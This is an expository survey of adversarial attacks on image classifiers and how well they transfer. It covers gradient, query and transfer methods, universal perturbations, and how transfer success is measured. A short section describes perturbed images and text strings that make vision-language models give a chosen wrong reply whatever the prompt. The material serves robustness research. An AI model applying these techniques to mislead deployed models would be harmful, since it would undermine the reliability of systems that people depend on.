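# Adversarial transferability across inputs and across models

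## Attacks on a classifier that can only be queried

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input is usually a photograph. An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each class, such as panda or truck, and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker adds a faint pattern, the perturbation, to the unaltered picture, the benign input. If the picture shows a panda, a person still sees one, but another class now has the highest score. Adversarial transferability is the tendency of such a perturbation, or of knowledge gained in finding it, to work again on another input or another model. It matters most to an attacker who can see only the model's outputs.

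Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a class of their choosing, and got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label assorted photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable but the classifier still 51% accurate, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation near 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, close to a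 real one, that makes the network err.

"Close" needs a measure. Most of the work discussed here uses the maximum norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe as a limit on each pixel with no limit on how many pixels change. If $x$ is the benign input and $\delta$ the perturbation, the attacker must keep

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

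The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, set it at 0.03125 for CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes, and at 0.05 for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. On the 255-step scale that ordinary digital images use for each colour value, these budgets allow shifts of about 8 and 13 steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow 16 steps. A success rate means little without its $\varepsilon$. The norm also only approximates what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

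An untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the model must output a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

Access to the target model, the model under attack, also varies. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows its architecture and parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and can at most query the model by submitting an input and reading the output. Some models return a score for every class, and attacks on them are called score-based. Others return only the predicted label, and attacks on them are called decision-based. *Back in Black* (2021) rightly treats the decision-based setting as more restrictive for the attacker. The methods in the following sections mostly assume access to scores and a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries the attacker may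 make when attacking one input. Feng and colleagues set this budget at 10,000 queries.

### The margin loss

An attacker who receives scores needs one number that measures how near an attempt came to success. Write $f_j(x+\delta)$ for the score of class $j$ on the perturbed input, and $y$ for the true class. The margin loss of an untargeted attack is

$$L(\delta) = \max\Bigl(0,\; f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x+\delta)\Bigr),$$

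that is, the score of the true class minus the best score among the others, cut off at zero. Take a classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat, and let the attacker try two perturbations, A and B. The scores here are invented for the arithmetic.

| Input | Cat (true) | Dog | Fox | Cat minus best other | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With A | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
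| With B | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |

With perturbation B, the dog score is higher than the cat score, so the difference is negative and the loss is zero. A loss of zero therefore means the attack has succeeded, except in an exact tie. Perturbation A fails, since the output is still "cat", but the loss drops from 1.5 to 0.3, so the attacker knows that A points in a useful direction. An attacker who saw only labels would see "cat" before and after perturbation A and couldn't tell that it had helped.

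For a targeted attack with target class $t$, the difference becomes $\max_{j \ne t} f_j - f_t$. If the attacker had wanted "fox", B would have a loss of 3.1 − 1.2 = 1.9, down from 3.0 on the benign input but still well above zero. Feng and colleagues add a term that is infinite whenever $\delta$ exceeds the budget, so a loss of zero means that the label is wrong and the change is within the budget.

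The scores in these formulas are usually logits, the raw outputs that the softmax function converts into probabilities. An attacker who receives probabilities instead will see different margins, but they reach zero for the same inputs because the softmax preserves the order of the scores.

The targeted form goes back to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the margin term in that attack becomes zero once the target class has the highest score, and the procedure then continues to shrink the perturbation. A query attack with a fixed $\varepsilon$ doesn't need to shrink the perturbation, so it can stop when the margin term reaches zero.

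### Following the gradient

In the white-box setting the search is easy, because the attacker can compute a gradient: for each pixel value, the rate at which a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The loss in question is usually the one used in training, the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The attacker wants to push it up, whereas the margin loss has to come down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed to do this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

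$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x,y)\bigr),$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy. Each pixel value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. For a targeted attack the attacker computes the loss for the target class and steps the other way.

To explain why such a crude step works, Goodfellow and colleagues argue from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the pixel values. The perturbation $\varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $m = 0.001$, each value contributes only 0.00005 on average, but the total is about 7.5. If the signs were random, the contributions would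 mostly cancel and the typical change would be about 0.02 (for weights of equal size), which is why noise changes the score much less than a perturbation aligned with the weights.

The argument applies to deep networks, which are not linear, only if they behave almost linearly within the perturbation budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests that assumption and finds that networks are less linear along the signed-gradient direction than along a random one. The method still works often enough, but the gradient at the benign input can be a poor approximation of the gradient at the end of the full step.

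The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the standard way to maximise the loss over all perturbations within the budget:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

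Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For the maximum norm, the projection is clipping. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.02$. Two upward steps take it to 0.54. A third would take it to 0.56, but the projection returns it to 0.55. If the sign of the gradient then flips, the next step lowers the value to 0.53, a correction that the single-step method cannot make.

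Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, with its own gradient. One full step fooled it on 49.2% of the images, and ten small steps with the same $\varepsilon$ fooled it on 99.6%. To check whether the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final loss values for each image were close together, so they conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Though unproven, this conjecture explains why later authors so often use PGD when they need perturbations from a model whose internals they can access.

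### Without the gradient

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradient directly but could estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and querying the target to see how the scores move. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient would take about as many queries. For an ImageNet picture of the size above, it would take fifteen times the budget of 10,000 queries. The attacker therefore needs a way to find the direction with fewer queries.

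One way to attack such a classifier is to make the perturbation on a different model. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on a surrogate model, whose parameters are known, and submits the perturbed input to the target. Making the perturbation requires no queries to the target. (In an early version, the local substitute model attack, the attacker does query the target, but only to get labels for training the surrogate before attacking any given input.) Transfer attacks succeed less often than attacks on a model whose parameters are known. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, ten-step perturbations that fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images fooled seven other ordinarily trained classifiers on between 7.5% and 36.5%. Single-step perturbations were much weaker on ResNet-50 but did better on all seven, so a strong white-box attack can evidently transfer poorly.

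The attacker can also search without a surrogate, using only queries to the target. A method based on natural evolution strategies (NES) draws a batch of random perturbations around the current one, queries the target on each, and moves the centre of the search towards those with lower loss. SimBA, a simpler method, picks a direction from a fixed set and tries adding it to the image or subtracting it. These methods usually succeed eventually because each step is based on the target's own outputs, but they use many of their early queries to find out which directions are useful.

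The third route combines the two. The attacker first extracts something from a surrogate, such as a gradient, a starting perturbation or a small set of promising directions, and then corrects it by querying the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, defines combination-based methods this way and describes their aim as using fewer queries and succeeding more often. The methods differ in what they take from surrogates. Examples in *RobustBlack* (2024) include TREMBA, which trains a perturbation generator on surrogates and searches over the generator's inputs, and BASES, which uses the target's answers to reweight several surrogates.

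Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, report untargeted results for all three routes against one ImageNet target, ResNet-18. PGD perturbations made on ResNet-50 transferred to it in 35.5% of cases. NES alone succeeded on 99.0% of the images, with a median of 1,597 queries. Starting NES from the output of a generator trained on a surrogate and on earlier attacks on other images raised success to 99.7% and lowered the median to 1. How much a combination reduces the number of queries depends a good deal on the search it is added to, and NES is an inefficient one. SignHunter, a more efficient search that also uses only queries, already succeeded on 100% of the images with a median of 23, and the same generator lowered that median to 1 as well.

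The attack also depends on the surrogate. Feng and colleagues use the term "surrogate biases" for differences in architecture, training images or class labels between the surrogate and the target, and they warn that large biases can send the search in the wrong direction. In the closed-set setting, the attacker knows the target's training data, and experimenters usually train both models on the same set. In the open-set setting, the attacker doesn't know the training data, and the two models may share no training images or even classes.

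### Success and its cost

If an attacker tries $N$ inputs and succeeds on $S$ of them within both the perturbation budget and the query budget, the success rate is $S/N$. For a pure transfer attack, this is the share of perturbed inputs that the target misclassifies. Query attacks are also measured by the mean and median number of queries. Feng and colleagues and Yin and colleagues compute these over successful attacks only, so neither figure can be interpreted without the success rate. First-query success is the share of inputs on which the first perturbation submitted fools the target. Yin and colleagues use it to judge a generator's initial guess, before any search improves it.

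These numbers can differ sharply. Suppose an attacker tries ten inputs and succeeds on the first query for six of them, but needs 100 queries for each of the other four. The success rate is 100% and first-query success is 60%. The median number of queries is 1, since six of the ten inputs took only one, and the mean is (6 × 1 + 4 × 100) / 10 = 40.6.

The published figures show the same pattern. One generator that Yin and colleagues tested had a first-query success rate of 46.1% on its target and a median of 4 queries. Another, on a different target, had a rate of 57.9% and a median of 1. Once the first query works on more than half of the inputs that the attack eventually fools, the median is 1 and cannot fall further. The median also doesn't show how many queries the remaining inputs took. When NES was combined with a generator against ResNet-18, the median was 1 but the mean was 1,057.5.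 At least half of the successes took a single query, so the others must have averaged more than 2,000.

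## Transfer between inputs and transfer between models

The generator that reduced the median number of queries to one was trained using one model and one set of images, then used to help attack a different model on different images. A success rate measured after both changes can't show how much each one lowered it, so the two kinds of transfer need separate definitions.

### Four cases

Suppose an attacker uses model $s$ to make a perturbation for input $i$, adds the same perturbation to input $j$, and submits the result to model $t$. Let

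$$S(i,s;\,j,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the perturbation fools model } t \text{ on input } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The letters before the semicolon give the perturbation's origin, and the letters after it give the input and model it was tried on. The results below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The attacker made three perturbations on model $s$, one for each input, and tried each on all three inputs against both models.

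| Perturbation for | $s$, input 1 | $s$, input 2 | $s$, input 3 | $t$, input 1 | $t$, input 2 | $t$, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Sorting the eighteen trials by what changed gives four cases.

| Input | Model | Trial | Successes | Kind of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | $S(i,s;\,i,s)$ | 3 of 3 | None |
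| New | Same | $S(i,s;\,j,s)$ | 3 of 6 | Example-level |
| Same | New | $S(i,s;\,i,t)$ | 2 of 3 | Model-level |
| New | New | $S(i,s;\,j,t)$ | 1 of 6 | Both |

The one success with a new input and a new model came from the perturbation for input 3. It fools $t$ on input 2 but not on input 3 itself, so a perturbation can fail when only the model changes and still work when the input changes too. However, all three perturbations fool $s$ on input 2, so that input may lie close to a wrong class, where almost any perturbation would work. A column of ones like this is evidence about the input rather than the perturbations, which are better judged by their rows.

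*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports transfer rates for six ImageNet classifiers. One perturbation was computed for each network from 10,000 training images, so $i$ stands for a whole set, with a budget of 10 steps on the 255-step scale. The VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of both the training images and 50,000 new images. It fooled the other five networks on between 53.6% and 73.5% of the new images. The published matrix has no rates for the training images on a different network, so it doesn't isolate model-level transfer. But when the network stayed the same, moving to new images lowered the rate by at most 1.9 percentage points for any of the six, which suggests that the change of model caused most of the drop.

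The transfer rate also depends on direction. The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled CaffeNet on 57.2% of the images, while the one from CaffeNet fooled VGG-19 on only 39.9%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise warns that, for adversarial examples in general, easy transfer from model A to model B does not imply easy transfer back.

Some definitions, such as the one in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), count a perturbation as transferable only if it also fools the surrogate, the model on which the attacker made it. If $P$ perturbed images fool the surrogate and $Q$ of those also fool the target, the survey's transfer rate is $Q/P$. A perturbation that fools only the target is not counted, which is reasonable if the question is whether a success on the surrogate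 carries over. An attacker who only wants the target to err would count it, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) accordingly divides by the number of all adversarial examples. The choice of denominator makes no difference in the invented table, because every perturbation fools $s$ on its own input.

### Perturbations and knowledge

$S$ covers only a finished perturbation that the attacker reuses unchanged. Suppose that fooling a model on a new image takes 400 queries when the search starts from scratch and 60 when it starts from another image's perturbation. The old perturbation may well fail on the new image, so that $S=0$, but it has saved 340 queries by giving the attacker information about where to search. A search distribution, a set of directions or a trained generator can also provide such information. A single value of $S$ can't show whether this information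 transfers, so one has to run the attack with and without it and compare the successes and the numbers of queries.

Yin and colleagues had this wider sense in mind when they introduced the paired terms "example-level" and "model-level". Their abstract describes example-level transferability as the use of feedback from earlier attacks on other inputs. Their introduction instead describes it as a supposed fact about perturbations, that those "around different benign examples may have some similar properties", which would explain why the reuse works. One perturbation that fools a model on many inputs is their typical example, but the term is not limited to that case. Model-level transferability, in their account, is the assumption that something shared can pass from a surrogate to the target and help the attack there.

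Yin and colleagues treat the attack on each image as a separate task. They expect an attacker who has completed many tasks to know the target better and to have a better idea of which perturbation suits a given image. Learning all this from the target alone would take many queries, so the attacker learns most of it on a surrogate, which is why transfer between inputs is paired with transfer between models.

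The two improvements rest on different assumptions, though. Knowing which perturbation suits an image helps only if perturbations for different images have something in common. Knowing the target can help even if no two images share a useful direction, because an attacker can use the target's scores on earlier images to make a surrogate imitate it more closely. Feedback from other inputs then improves transfer between models, so the two levels are no longer independent.

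This definition is also so broad that it excludes little. "Some similar properties" could include a step size that worked on earlier images, and Yin and colleagues do list the magnitude of a perturbation among the things that attackers transfer. They are also not entirely consistent about generators. They cite TREMBA, which trains one, as an instance of example-level transferability, but elsewhere they place it among the methods that use only model-level transferability. Comparing the attack's performance with and without the borrowed item is more informative than the label.

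The same cases apply to knowledge as to perturbations, with "new" meaning new to whatever the attacker brings along.

| What carries over | New input, same model | Same input, new model | New input, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One perturbation reused on many images | A PGD perturbation from a surrogate | One perturbation from a surrogate, reused on many images |
| Knowledge | Scores recorded in earlier attacks on the target | The surrogate's gradient at the current image | A generator trained on a surrogate with other images |

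Knowledge gained from a surrogate model and other images can speed up an attack even when the first perturbation usually fails. In targeted attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier, Yin and colleagues found that NES alone needed a median of 610 queries, while NES with their generator, trained on a surrogate and on other images, needed 443. Both versions succeeded on every image. Since the median was far above one, the generator's first guess must have failed on at least half of the images.

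### Hard cases

The meanings of "fools", "input" and "model" can be unclear in particular cases. Universal perturbations are the easiest case. Such a perturbation has $S(i,s;\,j,s)=1$ for many inputs $j$, which is plainly example-level transfer. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, see no natural cutoff for how many inputs are needed, and they treat universality as a constraint on how the perturbation is made, which must not depend on the input. But a perturbation can become universal without that constraint. Gu and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the surrogate's gradients with a trainable layer, and when its inventors trained the layer on many images, the perturbations converged to a single one. The average of $S$ over new inputs can be used with or without the constraint and needs no cutoff. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli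 and colleagues obtained an average of just over 30% with a perturbation computed from 500 images and 78.9% with one computed from 10,000. It seems pointless to argue over which of the two should be called universal.

A perturbation may also work for one class only. Suppose it fools a ten-class model on 90% of cats and on nothing else. If the classes are equally common, its success rate is 90% over cats and 9% over all inputs, so anyone claiming example-level transfer has to specify the population of inputs. Park and colleagues call a perturbation "class-universal" when the images used to create it all come from one class. For targeted attacks, the target class has to be excluded. A perturbation that pushes everything towards "bird" can't make a model err on a bird, and Park and colleagues leave out images from the target class when they measure transfer between models.

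Generators are harder to classify. Gu and colleagues distinguish two uses of a generator $G$. If its only input is fixed random noise $z$, then $\delta = G(z)$ is one perturbation for all images. If its input is the image $x$, then $\delta = G(x)$ differs from image to image. In the second use, $S$ would record every trial as "same input", because each perturbation is tried on the image that produced it. But that image may not have been in the generator's training data, in which case what the generator learned from other images has transferred to a new one, even though no perturbation has. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) calls this kind of generator a "universal adversarial function", where "universal" describes the function and not its outputs.

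*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) claims that perturbations tailored to one sample cannot, by design, transfer to other data. This is a fair description of the attacker's aim but too strong as a claim about outcomes, because a perturbation's design doesn't determine the value of $S(i,s;\,j,s)$. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on models that process images and text, illustrates transfer between inputs with a perturbation generated from one image that misleads the model on a completely different one. Such transfer may be rare, and trials are needed to measure how often it happens.

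Noise heavy enough to erase the picture would fool any model on any input, making every $S$ equal to 1. The perturbation budget excludes such noise, so $S$ should be 0 whenever the perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$. Even within the budget, some inputs may lie so close to a wrong class that random noise of the permitted size is enough to fool the model, so only success beyond what such noise achieves is evidence of transfer. Targeted attacks should also be compared with chance. Park and colleagues shifted ordinary targeted perturbations sideways and found that the success rate fell to 10% beyond eight pixels. That is the chance level with ten classes, so the shifted perturbations had no useful effect, but it would be a hundred times the chance level with a thousand equally common classes.

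Papers differ on whether an input that the target already misclassifies counts as fooled. Under the margin loss, which Yin and colleagues use, it does, even before anyone has perturbed it. Their ImageNet target ResNet-18 misclassifies 28.41% of the standard validation images, so on an unfiltered sample with that error rate, an attacker who submitted every image unchanged would score 28.41%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead count any change of label, so unchanged images score zero. However, an attack can then succeed by correcting an error, as when a model takes a cat for a dog and the perturbation makes it output "cat". The two criteria agree on every input that the model classifies correctly before the attack. It is therefore best to leave $S$ undefined for the rest and, when comparing several models, to use the clean-correct subset, the inputs that all of them classify correctly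 before any attack.

Two copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds are different models, because they end up with different parameters and an attacker who knows one set does not know the other. Transfer between them is therefore model-level, though with very little surrogate bias. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) divides model transfer into three types: between different models trained on the same data or subsets of it, between different learning techniques, and between models that perform different tasks. Two copies that differ only in their seeds are about the narrowest case of the first type. The distinction between input-level and model-level transfer matters even for similar models because perturbations do not always survive small changes to a model. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that transfer is inconsistent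 even when the architecture stays the same and only the hyperparameters, the settings the trainer chooses, vary.

Park and colleagues tested the two-seed case directly. They made targeted perturbations on one ResNet-18 and tried them on another with a different random initialisation, and on a VGG16. For a fair comparison, they used only perturbed images that had fooled the first network. For every target class, ordinary perturbations transferred more often than universal ones. Evidently, a perturbation that works across inputs won't necessarily work across models. Universal perturbations can still transfer well in absolute terms. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), untargeted universal perturbations made on VGG-19 gave ResNet-101 an error rate of 61.2% on CIFAR-10, only 5.4% lower than on VGG-19 itself. This is consistent with Park and colleagues'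 result, which shows only that ordinary perturbations transfer better in the targeted case.

A fine-tuned model is closer to its parent than two models trained from different seeds are to each other. An earlier attack on CLIP, a widely used family of image and text encoders, assumes that the attacker knows the parent encoder but not the victim's fine-tuned version. Its inventors call this setting "quasi-black-box", and Huang and colleagues reclassify it as white-box. Judged by their parameters, the two encoders are different models, so the transfer is model-level. But Huang and colleagues have a point, because an attacker who has the parent knows far more than one who must use an unrelated surrogate.

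### Other names

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from work on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. An attacker can hold one part of the input fixed while the other varies. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) perturbs one image so that the model gives the same wrong reply whatever the user asks about it. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed string of text to steer the reply whatever image accompanies it. Both are example-level transfer in the terms used here, because the full input changes while the model stays the same.

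| Term | Used by | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-agnostic, universal | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | One perturbation | The input |
| Cross-data | Huang and colleagues | One perturbation | The input |
| Cross-domain | Huang and colleagues | One perturbation | The dataset that supplies the inputs |
| Cross-prompt | Luo and colleagues | A perturbed image | The text beside it |
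| Cross-image | Zeng and colleagues | A string of text | The image beside it |
| Cross-model | Guo and colleagues | Adversarial examples | The model's architecture |
| Cross-dataset | Guo and colleagues | Adversarial examples | The model's training data |
| Doubly universal | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | One perturbation | The input and the model |

Transfer of one of these kinds is weak evidence of transfer of the others. When Luo and colleagues changed the image as well as the prompt, success fell to nearly zero. It was also near zero when they changed the prompt and moved to a model with a very different architecture, and about 10% between two related models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. These figures are not upper limits, because they had optimised each perturbation for varied prompts but not for varied images or models. Huang and colleagues optimised one perturbation over ImageNet images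 and up to 64 surrogate encoders. They report success across inputs, datasets, models and tasks together, which they call "super transferability".

"Dataset" and "domain" are the terms most likely to mislead readers. Guo and colleagues use "cross-dataset" for tests that change the model's training data, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) uses it for models trained on different subsets of the same handwritten digits. Both are model-level transfer. Huang and colleagues define "cross-domain" in terms of different datasets, but they mean the source of the attacked images, so the model can stay the same. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* uses the same term for fooling networks that belong to another domain, so the model changes. Wang and colleagues sort transfer by model, dataset and domain. When a success rate is listed under dataset or domain, readers should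 check whether the inputs changed, the model's training data changed, or both.

"Transferable" on its own usually refers to transfer between models. *Deep Image Destruction* (2021), which studies networks that output images, uses "universal" for a perturbation that affects any input to a given model and "transferability" for its effect on another model. In the title of *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020), "universal" likewise refers to inputs and "transferable" to models. Gu and colleagues follow the same usage and call transfer between inputs "transferability across image samples".

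"Knowledge transferability" has yet another meaning. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) uses it to mean how well what a model learned on one task serves another. Gu and colleagues use the phrase in a similar sense when they hypothesize that models with high knowledge transferability make better surrogates to attack from. Yin and colleagues want to reuse the attacker's knowledge rather than the model's.

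## Why one perturbation can fool a model on many inputs

Universal perturbations are the simplest case of example-level transfer, but most perturbations are not universal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared several kinds of perturbation of the same length on the ImageNet classifier CaffeNet. Their universal perturbation changed the label of about 85% of images, while random noise changed the label of 10%. A perturbation made for one randomly picked image changed the labels of far fewer other images than the universal one did.

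### The original construction

Their algorithm starts with an empty perturbation $v$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding $v$ already changes the label of image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest score, and adds that change to $v$:

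$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \ \text{ such that }\ \hat k(x_i+v+r)\neq \hat k(x_i),\qquad v\leftarrow \Pi(v+\Delta v_i).$$

Here $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the classifier outputs, and $\Pi$ is again the projection. A correction for one image can undo the effect on another, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the training images. It looks for any universal perturbation within the budget, not the smallest one.

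The 10,000 training images included only about ten per ImageNet class. With the budget of 10 steps, the perturbations for the six networks still changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen images on their own network, and 39.2% to 74.0% on the others. In separate runs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image.

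A network has many such perturbations. Shuffling the training images produced five different ones for GoogLeNet, and the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

### Shared directions in the decision boundary

Random noise has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the distance from an image to the decision boundary before it changes the label, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet, that length is roughly 20,000, ten times the length of the universal perturbation. The best universal perturbation would be about as long as the random noise if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, so their orientations must be related.

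The decision boundary might have a similar orientation near different images. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction shows the boundary's orientation near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these perturbations for many images and found that most of them lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for unrestricted random noise and 85% for the universal perturbation.

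In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) worked out how much the shared orientation of decision boundaries can explain. Suppose that each image lies at distance 1 from a flat boundary and that the perpendiculars to these boundaries all lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. A random vector in that subspace has a component of about $1/\sqrt m$ of its length along any one perpendicular, so a vector with length of order $\sqrt m$ can cross many of the boundaries. Their theorem guarantees that some vector of length $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ changes the label of all but a fraction $\delta$ of the images, if the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract it for each image.

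For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, $m$ is at most $L-1$. With 1,000 classes and $\delta=0.2$, the guaranteed length is about 260 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise must be about 390 times that distance, so the guarantee is not much of an improvement. For deep networks, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, and the paper acknowledges that the flat model can't fully explain their vulnerability.

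The paper's preferred explanation is that the decision boundary is curved. If the boundary were flat, an image at distance 1 from it would never cross it by moving parallel to it. If the boundary instead bends around the image like a circle of radius 50, a step of $\sqrt{2\cdot 50-1}\approx 10$ parallel to the nearest stretch of boundary crosses it in either direction, so the attacker can either add or subtract the same perturbation.

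This argument has three premises. Near most images, the boundary must bend towards the image along some directions. Those directions must be largely the same from one image to the next. And the bend must be sharp enough for a step within the budget to cross the boundary. If the shared directions span $m$ dimensions and the curvature along most of them is at least $\kappa$, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation with a length of roughly

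$$\frac{\kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt m}+\kappa^{-1/2},$$

again in units of the distance to the boundary.

To test the premises, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary of LeNet, a small classifier, near 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. The boundary also curved towards unseen images along these directions. They drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions, each a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool the model. The vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars fooled it less often.

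The sampling test is good evidence that shared curved directions are sufficient for a universal perturbation, at least on a small network. For ImageNet networks, the paper shows cross-sections of the boundary instead of repeating the test. The boundary in these cross-sections is strongly curved along a perturbation from the original algorithm, which does not take curvature into account. The experiment does not explain why a network would have such directions.

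Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, repeated the curvature calculation separately for each class. Adding the most positively curved direction for a class to an image, or subtracting it, raised that class's score. Negatively curved directions lowered the score, and flat ones had little effect. Faint diamond-shaped stripes made one CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog. Because the calculation selects directions by class, some link between direction and class is built in, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the same stripes will work on almost any picture.

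They found that the score of class $c$ splits approximately into two parts,

$$F_c(x)\approx G(x_d)+H(x_\perp),$$

where $x_d$ is the component of the image along the direction $d$ and $x_\perp$ is everything else. To the extent that this holds, the effect of a push along $d$ depends on how much of $d$ the image already contains and not on the rest of the picture. Curvature then looks like a by-product of how the network scores classes.

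Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest suppressing the shared curved directions to make networks more robust, but Jetley and colleagues argue that a network uses the same directions to recognise classes, so suppressing them would reduce its accuracy.

### The perturbation as a strong feature

If a pattern raises the "frog" score on almost any picture, we can treat it as a feature of the class, at least as the network represents it. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) go further and claim that the image acts as noise added to the perturbation. They passed an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two separately through VGG-19 and recorded the scores for all classes. They then computed how closely the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part.

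To check the measure, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's scores were the more strongly correlated with the scores for the sum. They then made a universal perturbation for the target class "sea lion" and added it to an image. The scores for the perturbed image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the original image. An ordinary perturbation, made for that image only, gave the opposite result. Its scores correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image, even though the network misclassified that image. An ordinary perturbation evidently works by interacting with the image it was made for, which would explain why it has so little effect on others.

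The claim that images are only background noise also implies that an attacker shouldn't need the network's training images. Zhang and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations with the ImageNet training set and with three unrelated collections of photographs. GoogLeNet assigned between 58.9% and 60.0% of test images to the target class, whichever of the four image sets was used.

Some other results fit less well. Plain white images and random noise worked worse than photographs as a background, so photographs are not interchangeable with arbitrary noise. For untargeted universal perturbations, the perturbation still had the higher correlation, but it was less dominant. The "sea lion" feature also depended more on the network than on what sea lions look like. Perturbations that sent 50% to 83% of images to that class on their own network sent at most 1.7% there on other networks, except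 between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19.

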